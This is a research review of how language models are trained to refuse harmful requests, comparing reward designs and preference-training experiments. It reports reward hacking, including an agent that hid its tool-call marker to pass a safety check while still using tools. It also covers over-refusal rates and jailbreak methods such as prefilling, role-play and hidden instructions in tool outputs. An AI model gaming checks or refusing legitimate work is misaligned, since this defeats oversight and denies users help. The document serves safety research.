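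Even weak punishment can have a lasting effect if the animal has another way to get what it wants. Solomon describes an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer, who rewarded rats for taking one route to food, punished them for it, and then gave them a new rewarded route. The rats did not take the old route again. Many of the experiments in which the effect of punishment wore off offered no alternative, so the animals had to risk a shock or go hungry. Whiting and Mowrer's experiment is the closest animal parallel to contrasting signals, and it suggests that a reward and a penalty together might have a more lasting effect than a penalty alone. But the rats' new route led to the same food, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a model.

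### Old behaviour in a new place

A change of surroundings can also bring a suppressed action back, an effect called renewal. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food in one box. The experimenter then moves it to a second box, where pressing no longer brings food, until it stops pressing. Back in the first box, the rat starts pressing again. The boxes may differ in floor, walls and smell, as *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes. Mark Bouton argues in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that extinction leaves the original learning in place and teaches the animal to hold back in a particular setting.

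Punishment has the same weakness. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* cites experiments, including one by Bouton and Schepers, in which rats stopped pressing when they were shocked in the second box but resumed when they were returned to the first. Bouton and Schepers also saw pressing return in a third box, where the rats had received neither food training nor shocks. Punishment that completely stops a behavior in one place may therefore have little effect elsewhere.

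Fear can return after extinction too. Song and colleagues propose that when shocks stop suddenly, a rat infers that it is in a new, safe situation and keeps its memory of the dangerous one. They modelled an experiment in which rats first received three shocks, each paired with a tone. The next day, the rats heard the tone 24 times. Some received no more shocks, while others received five that became less and less frequent. The tapering shocks reduced the return of fear, both 30 days later and after reminder shocks. Five shocks that became more frequent were much less effective. The original version of the theory had inspired the experiment but could not reproduce this difference, so Song and colleagues added assumptions and tuned the model to fit the results.

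### Do inconsistent signals strengthen an aversion?

Animals rewarded only some of the time often persist longer after the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time, a pattern called the partial reinforcement effect. If this effect also applied to punishment, occasional shocks might produce a longer-lasting aversion than consistent ones.

Some animal research suggests that the effects of punishment or shock last longer after it stops if it was intermittent. Azrin and Holz concluded in their 1966 review that, while punishment continues, punishing every response suppresses it more than punishing only some, but that the response recovers faster afterwards. Hilton (1967) trained rats with a warning signal that was followed by a shock either every time or only sometimes. After the shocks stopped, the signal suppressed the rats' behaviour for longer if the shocks had been intermittent. However,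 Hilton notes that earlier researchers had great difficulty finding this partial reinforcement effect reliably in animals that learned only to connect a signal with an outcome, although it was well established for actions that animals perform to earn a reward. The study of tapering shocks by Song and colleagues is a further reason for caution, because an irregular pattern made fear less likely to return.

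An action that earns both food and occasional shocks often becomes more persistent. In 1964 Brown and Wagner trained some rats to run for food with a shock on some of the trials. These rats later persisted longer than consistently rewarded rats, both when every run brought a shock and when the food stopped. The strength of the shock also matters. In 1974 Linden found that rats persisted longer after training with 150-volt shocks on half the trials than with 175-volt shocks.

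One reason may be that the animal gets used to the shocks. Solomon notes that punishment works less well if its intensity rises slowly than if it starts high. A shock can also become a sign that food is coming. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (2018) explains that a shock becomes less aversive when it reliably precedes a reward. The order of shock and food makes a large difference. Cats shocked while eating were slow to eat there again, whereas cats that had learned to treat a shock as a signal for food could start eating within five seconds of one.

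Occasional punishment can still work when there is a good alternative. In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, rats could earn food from two levers, but every tenth press on one of them also brought a shock. The rats pressed that lever much less than the other, and preferred the safe lever even in a test without shocks. The experiment did not compare this with shocking every press.

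These results give little reason to make training signals inconsistent on purpose. If a grader penalises most harmful answers but rewards a few by mistake, the nearest animal parallel is an action that brings both food and shocks. Training an animal this way can make the action harder to eliminate.

### What carries over to AI training

Animal experiments can suggest hypotheses about language models, but they are not evidence about them. The most plausible parallel is that avoidance persists because the animal rarely experiences what happens when it stops avoiding. Similarly, a model that nearly always refuses produces few harmful answers for later RL to reward, the same shortage that weakens GRPO's signal as refusals improve. Refusals might therefore hold up well against later RL that rewards compliance. SFT should overcome them more easily because it supplies the compliant answers itself.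 Both predictions would apply however the developer had made harmful answers rare, so the parallel is not a reason to prefer penalties to rewards.

Renewal gives developers a reason to test refusals outside the setting where the model learned them, whether or not the model stores memories as a rat does.

The partial reinforcement effect has no obvious counterpart in the simplest RL update. Suppose a grader gives a harmful answer −1 nine times out of ten and +1 the other time, with a baseline of zero. The average update is the same as if every harmful answer received −0.8. The inconsistency adds noise and weakens the penalty, but nothing in the formula makes the result more durable. A rat can learn during training that a rewarded run often follows an unrewarded one. In ordinary RL, the rewards are not part of the text that a language model reads, so it has no similar sequence to learn from.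 Inconsistent rewards could still change a large network in ways the formula doesn't capture, but experiments on models would have to show this.

Some of the animal results probably depend on pain, fear and innate defences, which have no established counterpart in language models. Solomon describes rats that had learned to run to avoid a shock. When the experimenter later shocked them for running, they kept running for longer than if the punishment had been a loud horn. The rats already linked shocks with running, so the punishment strengthened the response it was meant to stop. If refusals worked the same way, penalising needless refusals could make a model refuse more, whereas the basic RL update predicts that it would refuse less.

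## Reward designs used to train refusals

Training refusals with RL requires a numerical score for each response, usually assigned by a second model called a grader. Published designs differ mainly in how they score answers between a bare refusal and full compliance with a harmful request, and in whether they also score the reasoning that many models write before answering.

### From written rules to scores

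Most current designs draw on three earlier methods. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses against written principles, so people have to rate fewer responses. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), such a document is still a crucial part of how the company trains Claude. In 2024 OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards, which split a safety policy into clauses and score a response on each one. Deliberative alignment, which followed later that year, teaches a model to reason about the written policy before answering. OpenAI used it for its o1 and o3 models, and Yuan and colleagues built safe-completions on top of it.

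*Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the style of rule-based rewards and gives its point values. On a harmful request, a safe response earns 1.5 points and an unsafe one earns 0. On a "sensitive" request, which looks risky but is harmless, a safe response earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1, so a refusal earns 0.5 in total and a safe answer earns 1.5. The model can also look up safety rules while it reasons. It loses 0.4 points for each faulty lookup, and its whole reward if it invents rules without looking anything up.

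Because the points for safety and compliance are added together, an unsafe answer to a sensitive request would earn 1 point, more than a refusal. The design therefore relies on the sensitive requests being harmless. In tests on an eight-billion-parameter model, the average over-refusal rate was 15.0% after SFT alone. RL then reduced it to 4.3% and raised the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 97.2% to 99.0%. The reward may not explain all of the improvement, because the model could either look up the rules or answer without them, and Wang and colleagues also gave extra weight to whichever choice was rarer in each group.

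### Safe-completions

The first of the two stages in OpenAI's safe-completions method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI adds the relevant safety policy to a request and tells a reasoning model to consult it. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model filters out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the remaining examples without the policy in the request, so the model has to learn to recall it. In these examples, the model answers harmless requests in full. Where the policy restricts a topic without banning it, the model gives general information and leaves out practical details. It refuses all other requests, giving a short reason and some alternatives.

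The second stage is RL, in which graders give each final answer two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 if the answer fully follows the policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for milder violations. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, but an answer can also earn it indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative. The reward is the product:

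r = h × s.

The table uses invented scores to compare this with an additive reward, h − λ(1 − s), where λ sets the size of the safety penalty.

| Response | h | s | h × s | Additive, λ = 0.5 | Additive, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful help | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Mild violation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Safe alternative | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

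When the reward multiplies the scores, fully helping with a harmful request earns nothing, however useful the answer is. When the reward adds them, the same answer earns 0.9 − λ, which is more than the bare refusal earns if λ is below 0.7. A developer who adds the scores therefore has to set the penalty λ high enough, and a more helpful harmful answer would need a larger penalty. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem for severe violations.

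The product can still reward a mild violation more than a bare refusal. In the table, the mild violation earns twice as much. If these four responses formed a GRPO group, the average reward would be 0.3, so training would make the mild violation more likely and the bare refusal less likely. This changes once the model often finds safe alternatives. In a group of eight with six safe alternatives, one mild violation and one bare refusal, the average is 0.525, and both the violation and the refusal fall below it. The product therefore works best if the first stage has already taught the model to offer good alternatives. It also gives zero reward to both a completely unhelpful refusal and a severe violation.

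OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model was to refuse any request that sought, or closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, it considers whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may, for example, give a broad overview of how car thieves work. But if a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give other users.

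### How safe-completions compared with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with safe-completions, but these two also differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users.

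In the controlled pair, safe-completions made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe when it was plainly harmless or malicious. Answers to malicious requests for help with illicit acts became slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones.

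Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time. The share of answers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

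The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An attack success rate that counts every violation equally would not show this improvement.

Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from how helpfulness was scored, because the automated grading scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, and a model that adds safe alternatives to its refusals will score higher on malicious requests almost automatically. Even the controlled comparison changed the SFT examples and the reward together, so it does not isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores. The requests came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, and the experiments did not measure resistance to purpose-built attacks or to further training. The improvement on requests with unclear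 intent still matters for how well refusals hold, because rewording a harmful request to sound legitimate is a common way to get past a refusal.

### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless requests

Another approach is to label each training request as harmful or harmless and use a different reward for each type. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe their version, TARS, in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They started with light SFT on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful requests, stopping early to keep the model's responses varied. The examples did not have to be perfectly safe, because RL would correct the behaviour later.

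For reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues used GRPO with eight responses per prompt. On harmful prompts, an automated moderation tool rates the final answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and 1 minus that rating otherwise. For example, an answer rated 0.3 for violence and lower for everything else would get a reward of 0.7. On harmless prompts, a general-purpose grader scores how well the answer does the task. In both cases, the reward is zero if the model does not mark off its reasoning correctly.

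A model can earn the full safety reward without refusing. Asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, it could leave the answer blank or say that cocktails are sweet. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model also began to refuse harmless requests, because nothing in training discouraged this.

Including harmless prompts in training lowers the average reward for refusing everything. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful. A refusal earns 1 on a harmful prompt and 0.1 on a harmless one, where a good answer earns 0.9. A model that refuses everything averages 0.55, while one that tells the two kinds apart averages 0.95. If 90% of the prompts are harmful, the averages are 0.91 and 0.99, so the gain from telling them apart falls from 0.4 to 0.08. Kim and colleagues tried shares of harmful prompts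 from 10% to 90%. Half of the harmless prompts in their pool were ambiguous ones that sound dangerous, because a model can recognise an obviously harmless request without learning much about the boundary between harmful and harmless.

AlphaAlign, which Zhang and colleagues designed, uses a simpler check. The training prompt tells the model to reason about safety first and then, if the request is unsafe, to reply with a set phrase such as "Sorry, I can't comply". A program looks for phrases of this kind in the final answer. The safety reward is

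harmful request: r_f V_f + r_a V_r

harmless request: r_f V_f − r_a V_r,

where V_f is 1 if the response has the right format, V_r is 1 if the answer is a refusal, and r_f and r_a are fixed amounts. On harmless requests, answers that are more helpful than the group's average earn a bonus. Below-average answers earn no bonus but lose nothing, so that differences in quality do not interfere with the safety signal.

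As with the reward-only and penalty-only schemes, the average update depends only on the gap between the rewards for refusing and answering, so the minus sign alone doesn't show that one kind of refusal is rewarded and the other penalized. Leaving the bonus aside, the gap is r_a for both kinds of refusal, in opposite directions.

The table shows how four reward designs treat the same responses, leaving out rewards for format. AlphaAlign's values are in units of r_a. "ASCL" is the method of Wang and colleagues.

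| Response | Safe-completions | TARS | AlphaAlign | ASCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, severe violation | 0 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful request, bare refusal | Low | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Harmful request, safe alternative with no refusal phrase | Higher | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Harmless request, refusal | Low | Low | −1 | 0.5 |

AlphaAlign gives a safe alternative no more reward than a harmful answer, so it trains the model to use a particular phrase. TARS and ASCL reward a safe alternative and a bare refusal equally. Of these four designs, only safe-completions rewards a safe alternative more than a bare refusal.

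### Rewards for agents

An agent can cause harm through a tool call even if it refuses the request in its reply to the user. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores both the tool calls and the reply. The researchers trained agents in a sandbox, a simulated environment that intercepts tool calls and returns results. Their training data included 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs that another model had written.

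A program first checks that the response ends properly and that its reasoning has the right format, and gives zero if either check fails. The rest of the reward depends on the type of request:

- For a benign request, the agent must make a valid tool call without asking for confirmation.
- For a malicious request, it must make no tool call, and its reply must clearly refuse.
- For a sensitive request, which is innocent but involves a risky tool, it must ask the user first. The sandbox answers "yes" or "no" at random, and the agent must then do as it is told.

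Sha and colleagues originally checked the agent's responses to malicious requests only for tool calls. The agent learned to pass this check by leaving out the marker that identifies a tool call, but it still tried to use the tools. They then trained a classifier to recognise refusals and multiplied its score by the result of the tool-call check, so the agent earns a reward only if it passes both. This penalises the mismatch between words and tool calls that *Before Retrieval Begins* found.

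The reward for sensitive requests also discourages guessing, because the answer is random and an agent that always acts or always stops fails about half the time. An agent that always asks for permission does badly on benign requests.

Sha and colleagues apply the same rule when a tool's output contains hidden malicious instructions. The agent must warn the user and wait. If the user approves, the agent earns the reward by carrying out the action, so the protection depends on whether the user understands the warning. This training teaches the agent to ask before a risky action, which may be sensible but is different from teaching it an aversion to the action.

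### When only the final answer counts

Safe-completions, TARS and AlphaAlign score the safety of the final answer but not the content of the reasoning. A model can therefore get the full safety score even if it plans how to help with a harmful request, as long as it refuses at the end. According to *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), such reasoning can expose harmful details even when the model refuses in its final answer.

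Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often reasoning and answers disagree about safety. They counted reasoning as safe if at least one sentence recognised the harm and used that to refuse, stop or change direction, or if a grader judged the whole text safe. Most of the disagreements they describe involve unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. (They call this "deceptive", but the measure does not show any intent to deceive.)

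On 313 harmful requests, the disagreement rate ranged from 0% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to 26.2% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Prefilling, an attack that supplies the start of the model's reasoning, raised the rate from 2.6% to 33.2% for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but only to 1.6% for gpt-oss-20b.

Zhou and colleagues blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. As evidence, they show that the models' internal activity separates harmful from harmless requests more clearly just before the answer than just before the reasoning. That fits their explanation, but models might also separate them better at that point for other reasons, such as having more text to go on. A more direct test is their comparison of rewards on the eight-billion-parameter model, with the rest of the training held fixed. These are the results under prefilling:

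| Reward | Reasoning that recognises the harm (%) | Safe answers (%) | Reasoning and answer agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.4 | 87.9 | 66.8 |
| Final answer only | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| Safety of the whole reasoning | 64.2 | 99.4 | 84.4 |
| Early recognition of harm | 71.6 | 93.3 | 81.5 |
| All three combined | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |

Rewarding only the answer raised agreement slightly under attack, and from 85.0% to 96.3% on ordinary harmful requests. But under attack, it left much more of the mismatch than rewards that covered reasoning did.

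The combined reward, called SARA, is

½ × (safety of reasoning × earliness) + ½ × (safety of answer).

Earliness is 1 minus the fraction of the reasoning before the first sentence that recognises the harm, or 0 if no sentence does. If a model writes 20 sentences and recognises the harm in the fifth, its earliness is 0.8, and the response earns 0.9 if its other scores are perfect. A response earns 0.5 if its answer is safe but its reasoning never recognises the harm, or if its reasoning is perfect but its answer is completely unsafe. Adding the scores this way could help explain why SARA led to slightly fewer safe answers than the answer-only reward did, although Zhou and colleagues did not test that.

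Sun and colleagues use four scores, which reward the model for assessing safety in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and giving constructive advice. A model grades each part using guidelines that a different model wrote for that prompt. They argue that a single score for the whole response is easier to exploit.

Scoring a model's written reasoning risks making it obscure. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier findings that this can happen when training puts pressure on the reasoning. A model might learn to write an early sentence that recognises the harm whether or not that sentence influences its answer. Developers who read the reasoning to find out what the model is doing would then learn less from it.

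### Rewarding unsafe exploration

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* proposes rewarding a model for harmful reasoning as long as it ends with a safe answer. According to the paper, a model that never considers how a request could be dangerous has to judge it by its appearance, and so refuses harmless requests that look bad. The proposed method, SEAR, is meant to teach a model to recover from harmful reasoning, just as a model working on a math problem can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and correct it.

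On harmful prompts, the reasoning earns a reward equal to its harm rating, up to 0.3, and the answer earns 1 minus its own harm rating. A model that reasons harmfully and answers safely can therefore earn 1.3, compared with 1 if its reasoning is also safe. On harmless prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness.

Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole response did not work. The answers soon became as safe as they could be, while the reasoning grew increasingly harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. The researchers then left out responses whose answers were already fully safe. They wanted the reasoning to become more harmful, but it became less harmful because safe reasoning and safe answers tended to go together in the original model.

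Giving the reasoning and the answer separate signals worked. SEAR compares each response's reasoning with the reasoning in other responses to the same prompt, and adjusts only the reasoning tokens. It compares answers the same way and adjusts only the answer tokens. As a result, an unsafe answer no longer makes the reasoning before it less likely, and harmful reasoning gets no credit for the answer that follows it.

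The researchers tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model and combined its resistance to attacks and its willingness to answer harmless prompts into one score, where 1 is perfect. SEAR scored 0.930, the summed reward 0.910 and the answer-only reward 0.892. They also replaced the start of the models' reasoning with harmful text and rated the safety of the answers on two sets of harmful prompts. SEAR scored 0.901 and 0.815, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the answer-only reward. The improvements are modest, but each model was an average of four training runs, so one lucky run is less likely to explain them.

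SARA rewards safe reasoning and SEAR rewards harmful reasoning, yet both are reported to improve behaviour under prefilling. SARA made the reasoning safer but slightly reduced the number of safe answers, while SEAR made the answers safer and deliberately left the reasoning harmful. Their tests used different models, graders and attacks, so the scores can't be used to decide which is better. Both studies trained the model to reach a safe answer after a bad start. SEAR did this by rewarding harmful reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues did it for SARA by starting half of their training examples with misleading reasoning. Training the model to recover may matter more than which kind of reasoning is rewarded. A practical drawback of SEAR is that anyone who can see the reasoning may find harmful material in it.

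### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, but say much less about the rewards they use. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the version of its Model Spec released on 29 October 2026, which is organised around five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes respecting firm safety boundaries, which OpenAI sets and trains its models to follow. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters, adds that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help them internalise it.

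In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and do not show what to do in difficult cases. This could affect refusals if graders or models learn from the examples, because graders are most likely to give inconsistent rewards in difficult cases.

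Anthropic said in January 2026 that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though Claude may not always live up to it. It had been more specific about refusals in its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet where, according to Yuan and colleagues, it reported preferring responses that both followed its policy and were more helpful. This resembles the aim of safe-completions, but Anthropic did not explicitly combine separate scores for harmfulness and for direct and indirect helpfulness.

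These statements do not specify how heavily training penalizes a harmful answer, whether a bare refusal earns less than a safe alternative, or whether graders score the reasoning. Safe-completions is the most detailed account from a major developer, but its description of the method omits the RL algorithm, the number of training prompts, and the mix of harmful and harmless ones. It also dates from August 2025, and OpenAI's statements about the new Model Spec do not indicate whether its latest models still use the same reward. An outsider who finds that one company's refusals hold up better than another's therefore cannot attribute the difference to rewards or penalties.

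## Experiments that compare training signals

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model to test how its reward affected its refusals, but researchers can train copies of an open model on different signals and compare their refusals. In the most direct comparison, the copies trained to prefer good answers over rejected harmful ones resisted attacks best. However, that experiment and several of the others changed the data as well as the signal, so the signal alone may not explain their results.

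### Imitation, reasoning and rejected answers

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. (This is a different Nguyen from the one whose team tested repeated requests.) One copy of each model was trained with ordinary SFT on 16,000 everyday instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Another was trained with SFT on examples that also included, before the answer, an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. The third was trained with ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

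ORPO adds one term to the imitation loss, the quantity that SFT reduces. With the setting that Nguyen and colleagues used, the total is

imitation loss + 0.1 × log(1 + 1/R),

where R is the odds of the preferred answer divided by the odds of the rejected one. (The odds are p/(1 − p), with p the typical probability of a token in the answer.) The extra term pushes the answers apart with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + R). That is 1/2 when the model finds the two equally likely and 1/100 when R is 99, so the push fades as the model comes to prefer the good answer.

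The researchers then measured attack success on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, where harmful requests are either stated directly or disguised in one of six ways. They measured over-refusal on 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Over-refusal |
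|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
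| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest attack success on both tests for every model, although its lead over SFT with reasoning on Qwen's StrongREJECT score is within the margin of error. It also refused fewer safe prompts than plain SFT, with a clear difference for Llama and Qwen, so a greater readiness to refuse can't fully explain its advantage over SFT.

The choice between ORPO and SFT with reasoning is harder because it depends on what the model is for. Out of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 safe but alarming prompts, Gemma trained with ORPO would let through about 34 attacks and wrongly refuse 316 safe prompts. Gemma trained using SFT with reasoning would let through 386 attacks and wrongly refuse eight safe prompts. A program counted the refusals of safe prompts by looking for stock phrases. This method can mislead, but in earlier work cited by Nguyen and colleagues, its results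 closely matched human annotations on XSTest.

The comparison between SFT and ORPO doesn't isolate the effect of adding a penalty, because the two used different data. ORPO used 11,179 examples, apparently all from BeaverTails, so it had nearly three times as many safety examples as SFT and none of the everyday instructions. The preferred answers may also have differed, because ORPO's pairs came from the original BeaverTails and the SFT examples came from a version prepared for an earlier study. More safety data could explain ORPO's lower attack success, but it would normally be expected to increase over-refusal, which fell.

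The missing everyday instructions may also have lowered Llama's scores on knowledge questions. On 200 multiple-choice questions, it scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after SFT with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO. Guessing would score about 25%. Running SFT on only the preferred answers from ORPO's pairs would be a simple way to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the data.

There are other reasons for caution. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Janiak and colleagues in which safety training with ORPO generalised worst of the methods compared. Nguyen and colleagues also left out RL, because the responses a model produces during training would have made the data harder to match. So their results support contrasting signals in the form of fixed pairs, but do not directly test GRPO.

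### What changed inside the models

In the same experiment, the researchers examined how each kind of training changed the computation behind a refusal. They calculated a model's "refusal direction" by subtracting its average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Comparing the directions from two copies of a model roughly indicates how similarly they represent refusal.

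In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Adding reasoning therefore changed the refusal direction more than adding rejected answers did. But adding rejected answers made the larger difference to attack success on WildJailbreak, so a larger change in the refusal direction does not necessarily make refusals more robust.

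Nguyen and colleagues tested which parts of a model affect refusal by replacing one part's activity on a harmful prompt with its activity on a harmless one, then measuring how far the model moved from refusing towards complying. A score of 1 means a complete switch, and a negative score means the part had been suppressing refusals. In Llama, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) scored −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After SFT with reasoning, a single late block of another type scored 0.90 and accounted for much of the effect, whereas after ORPO the effect was spread over several blocks.

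The pattern did not hold in the other models. In Gemma, both SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over the parts tested. WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded 44.2% of the time after SFT, compared with 3.4% after ORPO, so spreading a refusal across the network is evidently not enough to protect it.

The researchers also tried to correct the models with steering, which adds or subtracts the refusal direction while a model runs. Steering the ORPO-trained Gemma away from refusal cut its over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% and raised attack success only marginally. Steering Llama towards refusal ruined its general ability. After SFT, steering at a moderate strength cut its score on the knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero.

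From these results, they describe an "alignment trilemma". They want refusals that don't depend on a few fragile parts, that can be strengthened without harming other abilities, and that small edits can correct. None of their methods achieved all three. "Trilemma" suggests that the goals conflict, but three methods falling short on three models of similar size is not enough to show that. The researchers did not try combining rejected answers with reasoning, the obvious candidate for doing better. Some measurements are also unstable. When they ran the same ORPO-trained Gemma twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

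### Preference training before and after harmless fine-tuning

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared DPO with three kinds of steering, using the same number of safety examples for each. They started with three instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and later fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions to see how much of the protection survived. The table gives average percentages across the three models before and after that fine-tuning. "Flow" is the most effective steering method, and the other two barely changed the attack success rates.

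| Method | Role-play attack | Attack that suppresses refusals | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.1 → 73.5 | 28.8 → 39.4 | 20.5 → 16.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 → 43.6 | 1.7 → 14.9 | 27.7 → 17.5 |
| Flow steering | 30.8 → 60.2 | 19.8 → 35.8 | 28.1 → 30.8 |

DPO gave the best protection both before and after fine-tuning, but it also lost the most protection under the role-play attack, whose success rate rose by 40.9 percentage points. Much of that rise was not specific to DPO, since the original model's rate rose by 32.4 points after the same fine-tuning. DPO's advantage over the original model shrank from 38.4 to 29.9 points under the role-play attack and from 27.1 to 24.5 points under the other attack.

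By this measure, most of what DPO added persisted. The practical result was worse, because after fine-tuning, a role-play attack that had worked about once in 37 tries worked nearly half the time. Fine-tuning also removed almost all of the over-refusal that DPO had added. The DPO model had refused safe prompts 7.2 points more often than the original model, and after fine-tuning the difference was 0.6 points. Fine-tuning seems to have removed DPO's needless refusals more thoroughly than its useful ones.

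This experiment has no SFT or RL arm, so it can't show that the rejected answers made DPO's protection last. On the smallest model, DPO improved with more pairs, and it did better with pairs filtered for a clear contrast than with unfiltered preference data. DPO training on a single kind of harm, such as cybercrime, also carried over to harmful requests in general better than steering did, which is closer to a learned aversion than a habit of refusing particular prompts.

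### Learning from its own responses

The TARS study by Kim and colleagues compared reinforcement learning (RL) with SFT and DPO. Each method trained a copy of the same lightly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the same prompts and a similar amount of computation. The SFT copy imitated eight responses per prompt from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. For DPO, the researchers ranked eight responses using the TARS reward described in the previous section, made four pairs, and added an imitation term for the preferred response. The TARS copy learned from its own responses. Another copy was trained with RL but without written reasoning.

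The experiments compared the methods using five proportions of harmful prompts in the training data and four kinds of attack. TARS gave the best combination of resisting attacks and answering safe prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts made the RL-trained models safer but also made them refuse more, while it had little effect on the models trained with SFT or DPO. RL without reasoning did better overall than SFT with reasoning.

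The clearest figures are for attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. Among responses where the model finished its reasoning properly, as nearly all did, 5.6% of attacks succeeded against TARS and 27.0% against SFT. Under attacks that use computer-optimised text, the rates were 7.2% for TARS and 17.3% for SFT. These attacks often disrupted TARS's reasoning, which finished in only 69% of responses, compared with 92% for SFT. When the reasoning broke down, TARS still blocked 83.8% of attacks, compared with 78.9% for SFT.

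Reasoning and RL seem to protect against different attacks. SFT with reasoning was safer than RL without reasoning under the computer-optimised attacks, but less safe when another model rewrote the request. The researchers suggest that a reasoning model can write a harmful reply in place of its reasoning and still give a safe answer afterwards, while a model without reasoning has no such chance to recover.

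DPO's weak results seem to conflict with the good results for ORPO and DPO above. The choice of rejected answers may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues ranked responses by reward, so a pair could consist of two safe responses of different quality, whereas training on a pair with one safe and one harmful answer penalises the harm directly. This explanation fits Guan and colleagues' finding that clearer contrasts help, but neither team tested it.

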